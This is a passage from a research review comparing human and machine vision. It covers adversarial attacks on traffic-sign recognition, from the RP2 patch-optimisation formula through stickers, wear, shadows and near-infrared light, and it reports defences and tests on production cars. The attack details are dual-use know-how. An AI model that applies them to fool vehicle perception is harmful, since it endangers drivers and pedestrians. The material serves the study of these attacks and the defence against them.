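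Accuracy no longer reliably distinguishes people from machines. Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021), in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, tested 90 people and 52 models on 17 sets of altered images, with 85,120 human trials. The best models beat people on most of the sets, mainly because they had trained on far more images, up to about a billion. The models still made different types of mistake from people, although in many cases larger training sets reduced the difference somewhat.

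People in that study again saw each picture for only 200 milliseconds, which put them at a disadvantage. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) gave 19 students 2.5 seconds per picture, for a total of 11,400 trials. Training images from the web already include ordinary blur and noise, so the researchers invented six stranger distortions, such as rebuilding a photograph out of tiny unrelated pictures. The best models still matched or beat the best people, so short viewing time can't fully explain why people did worse than the models in 2021.

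### Whether adversarial images affect people

Adversarial examples look like the clearest proof that networks and people see differently, but several experiments have complicated this.

Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, showed people a wide range of adversarial images, from handwritten digits and photographs to patterns resembling television static. Participants worked at their own pace and picked the label they thought a computer would give. According to *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical review, participants guessed correctly at rates well above chance for most of the images. Zhou and Firestone inferred that people and machines use, or can use, at least some of the same image features to choose a label.

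Agreement between people and neural networks about adversarial images is weaker evidence that they see alike than it appears. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* re-examines earlier findings and reports five new experiments, in which agreement varied widely between participants and between images. People seemed to make educated guesses from superficial features such as colour. Someone who sees yellow and black stripes, for example, may pick "school bus" over "penguin" without seeing a bus. Agreement fell almost to chance once the researchers controlled the choice of images and the answers on offer. Even when people correctly guess a network's answer, this doesn't show that they misclassify the image themselves.

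In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) altered photographs in ways that fool many different networks and showed them to people for less than a tenth of a second. The participants then had to choose quickly between two categories, and the alterations influenced their choices. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) used fainter alterations and let people look for as long as they liked. Participants who saw two versions of a photograph were slightly more likely than chance to say that the one altered towards "cat" looked more like a cat, even when neither contained one.

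Both effects are so small that it takes many trials to detect them. If an alteration moves people's choices from 50% to 52%, an experiment with 10,000 trials will easily detect the change, because the typical sampling error is half a percentage point. But the alteration changes only about two answers in a hundred, on a question with no obvious right answer. The same kind of alteration can make a network classify an elephant as a clock with high confidence. The experiments therefore suggest that people and networks share some sensitivity to faint patterns, but they give no reason to think that such an alteration would make a driver misread a sign.

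The review on induction also describes work on why networks use such patterns. Networks trained only on adversarial images classified new, ordinary photographs well, so the patterns must carry real information about what is in a picture. When researchers removed the patterns from the training data, the networks became harder to fool but less accurate. Designing a car to ignore whatever people ignore may therefore make it somewhat less accurate on normal roads.

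### Vision-language models in 2025 and 2026

Vision-language models can answer open questions about a scene, which makes new kinds of test possible. They also matter more directly to driving now that Waymo uses one to interpret rare situations. *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors* (2026) compares a decade of models that describe images. The older models often recognised an object but left it out of the description, which newer ones rarely do. Newer models also misidentify objects less often, though a Gemini model mistook a lamp for a second gun.

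Recent benchmarks focus on tasks that remain difficult. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 questions that most people would find easy, in groups of four close variants. One question is how many mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The best five of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When a model had to answer every variant in a group correctly on repeated tries, those five averaged 85.8% and the weakest model scored below 20%.

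*Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) reports that visual errors accounted for 73% of the models' wrong answers on the exam. Misjudged positions, directions or paths made up 31% and miscounted objects 23%. Images appear in 316 of the 544 questions, or 58%, so visual errors were overrepresented. More time to reason helped the models much less with images than with text.

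The gap between 97% and 85.8% is smaller than random errors would produce. Four tries at each of four variants make 16 answers, and a model that erred at random on 3% of them would get all 16 right only 61% of the time. The leading models did far better than that, so they must tend to make repeated mistakes on the same questions.

*From Seeing to Reporting* (2026) found the same pattern when it asked models repeatedly to list the objects in an image. A model that reported or missed a real object in one call tended strongly to do the same in the next, with correlations of 0.60 to 0.98, and it often repeated invented objects too. Asking the model to review its own list brought no overall improvement on images of computer screens, while a second model was better at flagging possible errors. But models also share weaknesses. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) classified 8,573 failures by 24 models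 and found that, on tasks that at least five models failed, a median of 80% of the failures had the same cause. More than half of all failures were perception errors, and only 5% were abstract reasoning errors.

In a car, tracking can't correct an error that the network makes every time it sees the same object. A moving car gets a new view of the object in each frame, which may stop the error from recurring, but running the network repeatedly on one still image can't show how often that happens.

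*Humanity's First Exam* is a poor guide to how often models fail in general, because a question could become the starting point for a group only if at least one of five models had got it wrong in four tries and the failure would look absurd to a person. An older dispute shows that choosing images around the point where one side fails, whether people or machines, makes that side look peculiar. *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (2020) discusses an experiment that cropped photographs until most people could no longer name the object. Over the last crop or two, people's recognition rate dropped by 0.71, while the machines' rate dropped by only 0.14. When researchers let a machine choose the crops instead, the machine had the larger drop.

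However, selection does not explain everything. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), eight models failed the same 461 of 2,876 items in all three runs. GPT-6 Astra, added later, ranked first outright on 11 of the 21 abilities tested but trailed another model on colour perception. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) found that models undercounted objects, and the share they missed grew with the number of objects. When tracing a path through an image, they usually went wrong within the first step or two and never completed a path exactly. When comparing two images, they tended to answer "same" and missed real differences.

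People do these tasks by moving their eyes from one item to the next, but the models behaved more as though they had taken a single glance. Following a lane line through a busy junction is a similar task, although lane-keeping systems use specialised networks that may perform better.

### Road scenes and hazards

Brusnicki, Piccinini and Betz (2026), in *How Well Do Vision-Language Models Understand Sequential Driving Scenes?*, gave people and models the same sequences of frames from a car's camera. Eight people and more than 25 models answered seven multiple-choice questions about each sequence. Three of the people saw the frames in a grid, as the models usually did, and five saw them as a looping animation. The people scored between 54% and 65%, and the best model, Qwen-VL-Max, scored 57%.

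One of the people who saw the grids also scored 57%, but equal averages can hide different results. The table compares the two by F1 score, where 1 is perfect.

| Question about the camera car | Person | Qwen-VL-Max |
|---|---|---|
| Moving, stopping or stopped? | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Going straight, left or right? | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| How fast? | 0.41 | 0.31 |
| Following another vehicle? | 0.64 | 0.60 |
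| Speeding up or slowing down? | 0.37 | 0.12 |
| Is there a traffic light? | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| Is the road curved? | 0.40 | 0.68 |

The model was better than the person at recognising things visible in a single frame, such as a traffic light or a bend, but worse at judging movement, which requires comparing frames. All the models scored poorly on direction and acceleration, and giving them more than four frames helped little.

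These scores understate what people and cars can do on the road. Many of the images were small, and the "correct" answers came from written captions rather than sensors, with vague categories such as "high speed". A driver feels the car turn and brake, and a car measures its own speed and steering directly. The weakness would matter more if it extended to judging how other vehicles move, though lidar and radar could help with that. The models were general-purpose ones from 2024 and 2025, so newer or specially trained ones may do better. The human data may also contain an error, because two of the eight people have identical scores on every measure.

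Hazard perception also requires a judgement about what will happen next. Experiments show people videos and measure how early they predict or detect a hazard. Researchers have started to test models on related tasks. *BD-HazardVLM* (2026) covers latent hazards, or dangers that have yet to develop, on roads in Bangladesh. *Task-Aligned Stability Analysis of Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving Hazard Detection* (2026) examines how stable models' hazard judgements are.

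A fair comparison of people and models would stop the same clip at the same moment for both and include the time each takes to answer. In tests by Brusnicki and colleagues, Qwen-VL-Max took 2.4 seconds per query, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 33 m. Part of that delay probably came from communicating with a remote server, and a model running in the car could be faster. But a model this slow could recognise every hazard correctly and still answer too late for the car to brake for many of them.

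### Where drivers look and what networks use

An eye tracker records where a driver looks. Researchers can estimate something similar for a neural network by reading out how heavily it weights each region of an image, or by covering a region and measuring how the output changes. According to *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026), drivers look selectively, while most neural driving models give equal weight to the whole input. The paper lists several gaze datasets that engineers could use to make models more selective, including one with more than 1,200 driving videos and another with 2,000 accident videos.

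*Emergent Goal-Directed Attention in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) compared general models with recordings of people searching pictures for an object. Without any training on gaze data, the models prioritised much the same regions that people looked at, even when the object was absent. That requires some knowledge of where things usually are, like the knowledge that makes a driver check for a stop sign at a junction. The pictures were still, and according to the paper, use in driving would need tests on moving scenes.

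In other tests, a model directly predicts a driver's gaze. *Towards Physics-informed Spatial Intelligence with Human Priors* (2025) gave GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro a road image and maps of the driver's gaze in the previous five frames. Gaze usually changes little from one frame to the next, so a model could do quite well by copying the last map. A harder test is whether gaze data improves driving. *FocusDrive* (2026) trains a model on drivers' gaze in normal, risky and accident scenes, and uses the predicted gaze to help plan the car's path.

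A car shouldn't necessarily look where a driver looks, since its cameras don't share the fovea's narrow field of sharp vision. Even a network that closely matches human gaze may use different features within the regions it attends to. It could focus on a stop sign, as a driver would, but recognise it by its texture instead of its shape.

Most of the experiments with everyday objects also remove the need to look around. In the 2021 Tübingen tests, each picture was 3 degrees wide and appeared in the centre of the participant's vision. A stop sign 75 cm across looks that large only from about 14 m away, a distance a car at 50 km/h covers in one second. Drivers normally have to find the sign while it is small and off to one side, and while they are steering and watching traffic. The networks also get only a single image, without the tracking, lidar or map that could correct a wrong label. Recorded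 video restores the movement, but people and models still can't affect what happens next. Even in the simulation that tests the *FocusDrive* planner on 12,146 recorded scenes, the other road users don't react to what the car does.

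## Altered traffic signs tested on recognition models

Traffic signs are a popular subject for research on adversarial examples because an attacker can alter a sign without access to the car. Most experiments test a recognition model by itself. A classifier names the sign in a cropped image, while a detector also has to find the sign in the whole scene. Researchers usually report the attack success rate, the share of trials in which the altered input causes the intended error.

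### Why a small change can move a model's output

A linear classifier, the simplest example, multiplies the brightness of each pixel by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Suppose it receives 1,000 pixels with brightness from 0 to 1, and every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01. A total above zero means "stop" and a total below zero means "speed limit". An unaltered stop sign gives a total of 0.5.

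An attacker who knows the weights darkens each pixel with a positive weight by 0.06 and brightens each pixel with a negative weight by the same amount. Each change lowers the total by only 0.0006, but together the 1,000 changes lower it by 0.6, to −0.1. The answer changes to "speed limit", although a person would hardly notice the change in the image. If the attacker instead brightened or darkened each pixel by 0.06 at random, the effects would largely cancel out and would typically move the total by only about 0.02.

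For small changes to a given image, neural networks often behave roughly as if they were linear, so the attacker's software can calculate which way to change each pixel, make a small change, and repeat.

On a real sign, the attacker can't alter the background, and a camera may not pick up very faint changes. Suppose the attacker can change only 100 of the 1,000 pixels. Each has to change by 0.6 to lower the total by the same amount, which makes a patch that anyone could see. Suppose blur then halves the patch's effect at long range. The total falls only to 0.2, and the answer is still "stop". A patch of the same strength that works at both short and long range has to cover 200 pixels, a fifth of the image.

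### The calculation behind a physical attack

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, combined these constraints in one calculation, which they named Robust Physical Perturbations, or RP2. It searches for the alteration δ that makes this sum as small as possible:

λ‖M_x · δ‖_p + NPS + E_{x_i ∼ X^V} J(f_θ(x_i + T_i(M_x · δ)), y*)

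The term λ‖M_x · δ‖_p keeps the alteration δ small. M_x is the mask, a grid of zeros and ones the size of the image, and multiplying δ by it removes every change outside the permitted area. The bars with the subscript p measure the size of what remains, which is the sum of the absolute changes when p = 1 and the square root of the sum of their squares when p = 2. The number λ sets how heavily size counts, so a larger λ gives a fainter alteration and usually a weaker attack.

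NPS is the non-printability score, which penalises colours that a printer can't reproduce:

NPS = Σ_{p̂ ∈ R(δ)} Π_{p′ ∈ P} |p̂ − p′|

R(δ) is the set of colours in the alteration, and p̂ is one of them. P is the set of printable colours, and p′ is one of those. For each colour in the alteration, the formula multiplies its distances from all the printable colours. If the printer can match a colour exactly, one of those distances is zero, so the colour adds nothing to the total.

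The last term makes the attack work under varied conditions. X^V is the range of images of the sign at different distances, angles and light levels, both real photographs and computer-generated variations. Each x_i is one image from that range, and T_i moves, turns and scales the alteration to fit the sign in that image. The classifier is f_θ, with trained weights θ, and y* is the wrong label the attacker wants. The loss J is a number that grows as the classifier's answer gets further from y*, and E averages this loss over the images. In the toy example, averaging over near and far views would push the search towards the 200-pixel patch.

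RP2 needs full access to the classifier. An attacker without that access can use a transfer attack, designing the alteration on a model they can inspect and then using it on the real target.

The results are now dated, and they come from two small classifiers that the team built. LISA-CNN distinguished 17 American signs, and GTSRB-CNN distinguished German signs plus the American stop sign. The researchers photographed altered stop signs from 15 combinations of distance and angle, between 1.5 and 12 m away. LISA-CNN classified both a poster with a subtle pattern and a sign with abstract-art stickers as a 45 mph speed limit in all 15 photographs. With graffiti-style stickers, it did so in 10, and four of the five exceptions were at 1.5 m. GTSRB-CNN classified the sign with abstract-art stickers as a speed limit of 80 in 12 of 15 photographs.

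The team also filmed the signs from a car moving at up to 32 km/h and checked every tenth frame. The art stickers succeeded in 84.8% of these frames against LISA-CNN and 87.5% against GTSRB-CNN.

People had cropped every image by hand to put the sign in the position the attack was designed for. When Eykholt and colleagues used less exact automatic crops, the art stickers produced the intended label only 70% of the time on LISA-CNN and 60% on GTSRB-CNN. The classifiers were still wrong at least 90% of the time, which could be just as dangerous.

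The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) reported that several studies had found such signs harmless to detectors, which are more common in cars than classifiers. More recent evidence contradicts this. In *AdROD*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026) digitally added an RP2 patch to stop signs in ordinary photographs. An undefended detector from YOLO, a widely used family of fast detectors, missed, mislabelled or misplaced the sign in 70% of the photographs.

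### What people notice

Some alterations are visible to people but look too ordinary to raise suspicion. Graffiti on a stop sign is common enough that few drivers would suspect an attack. *Fall Leaf Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Classification* (2024) uses a leaf, which is even less suspicious because it could have come from a nearby tree. *Snowball Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Classification* (2025) uses obvious patches of snow, since drivers are used to reading signs that are partly covered by it. A search algorithm finds the positions that most disrupt classification.

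Other attacks use light and leave no mark on the sign. Some use shadows or patches of light, which people can see but which look ordinary. Gupta and Passerone also describe GhostStripe, which uses flickering LEDs. People can't see the flicker, but many cameras read out an image row by row, so it appears in the image as stripes across the sign.

People can't see near-infrared light, but many camera chips respond to it. In *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain*, Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues (2026) used this light to make models misread signs. Success rates reached up to 100% in physical tests, some of which were run from a car moving at up to 30 km/h. The attack assumes a camera without an infrared filter. The researchers argue that many cars have such cameras, because filters are costly and make it harder to see in low light. They disclosed their findings to Mercedes,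 Mobileye, Tesla and two makers of camera chips.

They also assume a car that relies on cameras alone. A stored map might expose the error, but Zimmer and colleagues reply that maps can be missing or out of date, and that a car would probably brake if it read a 20 km/h sign where its map listed 80. This reply is plausible for a false low limit but less convincing for a hidden stop sign, because a cautious car could stop where its map shows one.

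Patches around the edge of a sign don't cover the number or symbol in the middle, where drivers look. In *The Outline of Deception*, Ji, Hu and colleagues (2025) matched the patch's colour and texture to the sign and covered less than 10% of the image on average. But they judged how noticeable the patches were by image statistics, not by asking people. On one of these, structural similarity, the edge patches scored 0.929 out of 1. An older kind of attack, a small square patch, scored better, at 0.959, although Ji and colleagues describe ordinary patches as conspicuous. A bright square changes few pixels, so it can score well and still be easy to notice.

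The best evidence from people concerns simulated wear. In *Adversarial Wear and Tear*, Irshad, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained an image generator on 2,272 pictures of damaged signs and 2,257 of undamaged ones. The generator represents rust, fading, cracks and dirt as a list of numbers, the "damage style code", and can apply that damage to a clean sign. Their attack, AdvWT, starts from a random code and tries 30 variations at a time. It keeps the one that most lowers the classifier's confidence, then allows stronger damage and repeats until the classifier makes a mistake or the damage reaches a set limit. It needs only the classifier's confidence scores, not its weights.

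Thirty-two people aged 23 to 35 rated pictures of signs from 1 (highly unrealistic) to 5 (highly realistic). Real signs averaged 4.17, simulated wear 3.66, laser beams 2.17 and simulated shadows 1.66. The statistical test compared all four kinds of picture at once, so it confirms that the ratings differed, but not that signs with simulated wear passed for real ones. The participants had unlimited time and a clear picture, and 17 had a background in computer vision, so drivers would probably notice less.

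The ratings measure realism, though, and the participants didn't have to read the signs. A badly corroded speed limit sign can look real even if nobody can read it. The researchers also chose a damage limit high enough for the attack to succeed about 98% of the time on their test images, so the high success rate is partly a result of that choice. Without a test of how well people read the same signs, we can't tell how many of these errors only machines would make.

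The table compares the families. The figures for lasers, shadows and reflected light come from Irshad and colleagues, who reran other teams' methods. In those three rows and the row for simulated wear, each range gives averages over eight classifiers on two collections of signs.

| Alteration | What people can see | Model | Setting | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-sign poster (2017, history) | Subtle pattern across the sign | LISA-CNN | Physical, 1.5–12 m | 100% |
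| Stickers (2017, history) | Graffiti or abstract shapes | LISA-CNN, GTSRB-CNN | Physical, 1.5–12 m | 67–100% |
| Laser beam (2021 method, history) | Bright beam across the sign | Eight classifiers | Digital | 60–70% |
| Shadow (2022 method, history) | Simple dark shape | Eight classifiers | Digital | 73–81% |
| Reflected light (2023 method, history) | Patch of light | Eight classifiers | Digital | 85–87% |
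| Simulated wear (2025) | Rust, fading, cracks, dirt | Eight classifiers | Digital | 91–93% |
| Edge patch (2025) | Altered rim | Four classifiers | Digital | 80–92% |
| Edge patch (2025) | Altered rim | GTSRB-CNN | Physical, 0.5–1.5 m | 78% |
| Near-infrared light (2026) | Nothing | Classifiers and detectors | Physical, some from a moving car | up to 100% |

These rates aren't a fair ranking of the attacks, because the tests used different models, signs and distances. Digital tests also leave out the effects of printing, weather and the camera. Irshad and colleagues did print a 50 km/h sign with simulated wear and photograph it indoors and outdoors. The classifier misread it in the examples they show, but they give no success rate.

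Transfer attacks, which are designed on one model and used on another, usually succeed much less often. When simulated wear designed on one classifier was tried on others, average success fell to between 45% and 64% on one collection of signs and between 28% and 41% on the other. The success rate of the printed edge patches fell from 78% to between 43% and 52% on three classifiers they were not designed for. An attacker who can't inspect the car's own model should expect rates closer to these.

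Natural wear is also much less harmful than wear chosen by a search. In the AdvWT study, a classifier with ordinary training read 90.1% of real damaged signs correctly. As in the toy example, random damage mostly doesn't push the output in any one direction.

### Defences and the attacks they answer

Adversarial training adds altered images, with their correct labels, to the training data. Irshad and colleagues applied simulated wear to half of their training images. The classifier's accuracy on attacked signs rose from 4.6% to 50.7% on one collection and from 1.3% to 36.4% on the other, so it still misread about half of the attacked signs in the first and nearly two-thirds in the second. The benefit for ordinary driving is more convincing. Accuracy on real damaged signs rose from 90.1% to 95.4%, while training on general image faults such as blur raised it only to 93.4%. Accuracy on clean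 signs didn't fall.

The same team also tried cleaning images before the classifier received them, using a diffusion model, a type of image generator that removes noise step by step. This raised accuracy on attacked signs from about 0% to 49% on one collection, but lowered accuracy on clean signs from 99.7% to 86.4%. Cars pass far more clean signs than attacked ones, so always running this defence would probably cause more misreadings than it prevented.

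Defences designed for one kind of attack can work very well against it. *Secure Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) reports that painting over suspected light patches gave an average accuracy gain of 54.8% on three models. The detector that Zimmer and colleagues built for their own infrared patterns reached an F1 score of up to 99%. Khan, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Traffic Sign Recognition Under Visual Perturbations*, compared models under digital shadows, light patches and obstructions. Networks with a spatial transformer, a component that learns to straighten and rescale the sign before classifying it, were the most resistant.

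Defenses often fail when the attack changes. Wu and colleagues tested a program that finds and removes patches. It cut the failure rate on traffic lights with one kind of patch from 44% to 6%, but made no difference on stop signs, because it was built for square patches with fine, noisy textures. Adversarial training on patched stop signs cut the failure rate on stop signs from 73% to 19%, but on people with rectangular patches only from 69% to 68%.

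AdROD, the defence that Wu and colleagues published in August 2026, does not train on attacks. It relies on the attacker having to prepare a patch in advance. For each frame, a small network turns random numbers into ten slightly different versions of the detector. Each version receives the image with its pixels rearranged in small blocks, in a pattern it has learnt to handle. A patch that hides a sign from one version is less likely to hide it from all ten. When the versions disagree strongly about a possible object, the software treats this as evidence of an attack and keeps the detection even if its confidence is low.

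AdROD-I runs all ten versions continuously. AdROD-II saves computing time by running one detector and tracking what it finds. If a tracked sign disappears abruptly and stays missing for three frames, the software runs the other versions until one finds the sign again.

Wu and colleagues drove towards a stop sign with a printed patch on a private road, starting 20 m away. AdROD-I failed in 2.5% of frames on average and AdROD-II in 5.8%. Both failed more often in a third-party vehicle security challenge, which used a different camera and a car travelling at 20 km/h. There, two patches defeated the undefended detector in 76% and 72% of frames, and the AdROD versions in 22% to 35%. These percentages are consistent with only 29 frames for one patch and 32 for the other, or about three seconds of video each, so the exact rates are uncertain.

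The patches in both road tests targeted the undefended detector. In digital tests, the researchers also designed patches to defeat AdROD itself, using knowledge of every part of the system except the random numbers in use at the time. The best of these patches raised AdROD-I's failure rate from 19.5% to 25.7%. Patches also designed to make the ten versions agree with each other were less effective. These tests provide stronger evidence than most defences have, though the people who built the defence also designed the attacks. AdROD defends only against hiding attacks, which stop a system from detecting a real object, and not against appearing attacks, which make a system detect an object that isn't there.

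*Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and Pesé), also from August 2026, presents LAMDA, a method that uses a vision-language model as a teacher for a sign classifier. The vision-language model describes each type of sign in a sentence, such as "octagonal red sign; mandatory stop". A text encoder then turns the descriptions and the signs' names into lists of numbers. During training, LAMDA rewards the classifier for producing image features close to the encoded description of the correct sign. It also uses similarities between the names to teach the classifier which signs are related. The language components are needed only for training, so the finished classifier is no slower.

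In digital tests, LAMDA improved accuracy on every combination of four classifiers, two collections of signs and three attacks. The largest gain was from 42.3% to 55.5%, under simulated natural light. Each of nine other defences lowered accuracy on at least one combination. Compressing the image, for example, raised one classifier's accuracy against RP2 by 8.7 percentage points but lowered it against shadows by 11.8. When the team replaced the sign descriptions with irrelevant content, accuracy against shadows fell instead of rising, so the meaning of the text seems to matter.

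The physical test used only four photographs of one 35 mph sign with a patch on it, taken from 0.76 to 4.58 m away. Four classifiers read each photograph, and 6 of the 16 readings were correct with ordinary training, compared with 12 of 16 with LAMDA. Even if the readings were independent, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 7% of the time, and they are not independent, because the classifiers all read the same photographs.

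MohajerAnsari and colleagues also left attacks designed against LAMDA itself to future work. They prepared the digital attacks on two fixed models and reused them unchanged. They allowed only unaltered images in training, so they excluded adversarial training from the comparison. The digital results suggest that language helps, but it isn't clear how much of that benefit would remain against an attacker who knew language was being used.

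### From single frames to a moving car

Many photographs in the physical tests were taken from so close that a car would read the sign too late to respond. The edge patches were on A4 paper, and a sign 21 cm wide seen from 1.5 m looks as large as a 75 cm stop sign seen from about 5 m. A car at 50 km/h covers that distance in less than half a second, so it could not stop at the line.

The effect of a patch also changes as the car approaches the sign. In the outdoor test by Wu and colleagues, the patch had no effect on the undefended detector between 20 and 12 m, because the camera couldn't capture enough of its detail. It then hid the sign in 78% of frames between 12 and 8 m, in all of them between 8 and 4 m, and in 46% at closer range. With braking at 7 m/s² and a reaction time of half a second, as in the earlier sensor comparison, a car at 40 km/h needs about 14 m to stop. Spatial memorisation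 keeps a detected sign in memory until the car has passed its position, so a car that detected the sign at 20 m could stop in time even though the patch later hid the sign completely.

In *Attention-Aware Temporal Adversarial Shadows on Traffic Sign Sequences*, MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues (2025) designed a single adversarial shadow to work across a sequence of images as a car approaches the sign.

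An average rate also doesn't show how the errors are spread across frames. Suppose a patch hides a sign from the detector in 80% of frames on average, each approach lasts 20 frames, and the car stops once it has detected the sign in three of them. If the frames were independent, the car would have a 79% chance of stopping. But neighbouring frames look alike, so a detector that fails on one will often fail on the next. The patch might hide the sign in every frame on four approaches out of five and in none on the fifth, which gives the same 80% average but only a 20% chance of stopping.

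An attack's success also depends on how the car combines frames. Eykholt and colleagues assumed that a car would take a majority vote. Their art stickers succeeded in about 85% of frames, so the attack would usually work under that rule. A rule that accepts a sign after only a few detections is harder to defeat with a hiding attack, but it also accepts more false signs.

Wu and colleagues used a driving simulator to test a car's complete approach to a sign. The car began to stop after detecting the sign in three frames within a short period, including two in a row. Without an attack, it always stopped safely at speeds from 20 to 40 km/h. With a patch on the sign, the undefended car did worse as its speed rose, probably because it had fewer frames in which to detect the sign. At 40 km/h, it missed more than half of its stops when the researchers shifted the patch's lightness 60% of the way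 towards that of its surroundings. Fully matching the lightness weakens the attack, but the car still missed more than 10% of its stops.

AdROD-I missed no stops at any speed, while AdROD-II rarely missed one at 40 km/h because it takes time to detect that a sign has disappeared. On a small computer of the kind used in vehicles, AdROD-I could process only 5.4 frames per second, so a car at 40 km/h would travel about 2 m between frames. In the simulator, AdROD-I still missed no stops at similarly low frame rates, though the test covered only one type of patch and one stopping rule.

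## Altered traffic signs tested on cars in production

Carmakers generally don't publish their sign-recognition software, so anyone trying to fool a production car has to rely on a transfer attack. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) ran the first large test of how often such attacks work on real cars. They tested four models from top-selling US brands, and all four models need a driver. By their estimate, the systems in these cars made up at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the US in 2023.

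### Two successes in thirty

Wang and colleagues chose three hiding attacks that had already worked, with physical signs, on models other than the ones their designers used: RP2, by Eykholt and colleagues; SIB, published by Zhao and colleagues in 2019; and FTE, published by Jia and colleagues in 2022. They prepared each attack on two detectors, YOLO v5 and the older Faster R-CNN, for a stop sign and a 25 mph speed limit sign, which gave six altered versions of each sign. Not every car recognises both types, so they had five pairings of car and sign, and 30 combinations of car and altered sign.

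The researchers tested each combination three times, driving past the sign at about 5 mph on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons. They counted the attack as failed if the correct sign appeared on the dashboard.

Two of the 30 combinations worked every time, both against the stop-sign function of the same car, and the other 28 always failed. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% reported in the original papers for the same three attacks on unfamiliar models.

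Results varied so much between cars that the average is of little use to any particular owner. On one car, two of the six altered stop signs worked in every run, while on the other three cars nothing worked. Wang and colleagues concluded that some commercial systems are more vulnerable than the models academics test, but could only guess why. The maker may have tuned the system to avoid false alarms, which makes it quicker to discard a doubtful sign, or it may still use an older network because new designs take years to reach production.

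The best earlier evidence that altered signs could fool a real car came from FTE, by Jia and colleagues. They reported success on a commercial system, but they tested only one car model and tried each attack once. The newer results suggest that their success depended heavily on which car they tested.

Three runs per combination is still very few, but the researchers estimated that 30 would take at least ten hours per car, by which time the light would have changed completely. A pattern that works half the time will fail all three runs one time in eight. But if many of the patterns had worked about half the time, the team would have recorded plenty of mixed results, and they recorded none. The true rates under the test conditions were therefore probably close to 0% or 100%. Results under other conditions are less certain, because all the tests took place in bright sun and at walking or jogging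 pace.

UC Irvine (2025), where most of the team worked, announced in a press release that stickers on signs can confuse self-driving vehicles. The release quotes Wang as saying that anyone with a graphics card, a colour printer and some free software could make the stickers. That is true, but the stickers didn't work on most of the cars.

### What a car's memory does to an attack

Wang and colleagues found that the low success rate is probably due to cars remembering signs after they disappear from view. They showed each car a sign for 1 to 3 seconds, then hid it. After 60 seconds, three of the four cars still displayed the sign. Ordinary tracking would have dropped it long before then, so these cars must use spatial memorisation. Memorisation is sensible on a normal road, where a lorry may block the view of a sign the camera has already read.

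Storing detected signs in memory makes it much harder to hide a real sign from the car and much easier to make a false one appear, because a single detection is enough to store a sign. An attack that hides a sign therefore has to work at every moment when the car could detect it, while an attack that adds a false sign has to work only once.

If a car has ten independent chances to detect a sign, a hiding attack that works 90% of the time at each chance will hide the sign throughout the approach with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. An appearing attack that works 10% of the time at each chance will succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. The hiding attack is therefore about half as likely to succeed over the whole approach, even though its success rate at each chance is nine times as high.

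Wang and colleagues built this into two new measures, SysHA for hiding attacks and SysAA for appearing attacks. They divide the approach into segments of length v × t, where v is the car's speed and t is the shortest time it needs to store a sign. An approach of length d then gives the car m = d/(v × t) chances. If h₁ to h_m are the hiding attack's success rates in the segments, a₁ to a_m are the appearing attack's, and the segments are independent,

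SysHA = h₁ × h₂ × … × h_m

SysAA = 1 − (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) … (1 − a_m)

The team printed the attacks, measured them outdoors at distances of 0 to 30 m, and averaged the results over speeds of 25, 30 and 35 mph and storage times from 0.05 to 1 second. The table compares the frame-by-frame rates with the rates after allowing for memory.

| Attack on a stop sign | Model | Frame by frame | With memory |
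|---|---|---|---|
| RP2, hiding | The one it was designed on | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| SIB, hiding | The one it was designed on | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| FTE, hiding | The one it was designed on | 47.5% | 5.2% |
| RP2, hiding | Six others | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| SIB, hiding | Six others | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| FTE, hiding | Six others | 35.7% | 11.0% |
| SIB, appearing | The one it was designed on | 29.1% | 87.6% |
| SIB, appearing | Six others | 31.7% | 64.2% |

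Measured frame by frame, SIB appears better at hiding signs than at making the system detect signs that aren't there, but the order reverses when the system remembers signs it has detected. With memory included, RP2 also does worse on the model it was designed on than on unfamiliar ones. On the model it was designed on, it hid the sign almost perfectly beyond 20 m but in only 10% of frames between 5 and 10 m, and failing over one stretch is enough for the system to register the sign.

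Some attack designs also help less under the new measures. Zhao and colleagues placed a small pattern for short range inside a larger one for long range. When Wang and colleagues added this nested design to an RP2 appearing attack, the frame-by-frame success rate rose from 67.6% to 82.8%. With memory taken into account, the rate rose only from 98.2% to 100%, because the simpler version was already almost certain to work at some point.

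For transferred hiding attacks, the calculation gives an average of 12.6%, fairly close to the 6.67% on the cars. This is only weak evidence that memory is a major cause of the failures. The calculation assumes normal road speeds, but the cars drove very slowly. It also treats the segments as independent, and neighbouring frames rarely are.

The slow speed probably favoured the cars. If a car needs one second to store a sign, it has about 13 chances over the last 30 m at 5 mph, but fewer than two at 35 mph. The attack that succeeds 90% of the time at each chance would then hide the sign about 25% of the time at the lower speed and more than 80% at the higher one. Motion blur at higher speeds might weaken both the printed pattern and the camera's view of the sign, so the real difference could be smaller. Still, the 28 failures are weaker evidence of safety at 35 mph than in a car park.

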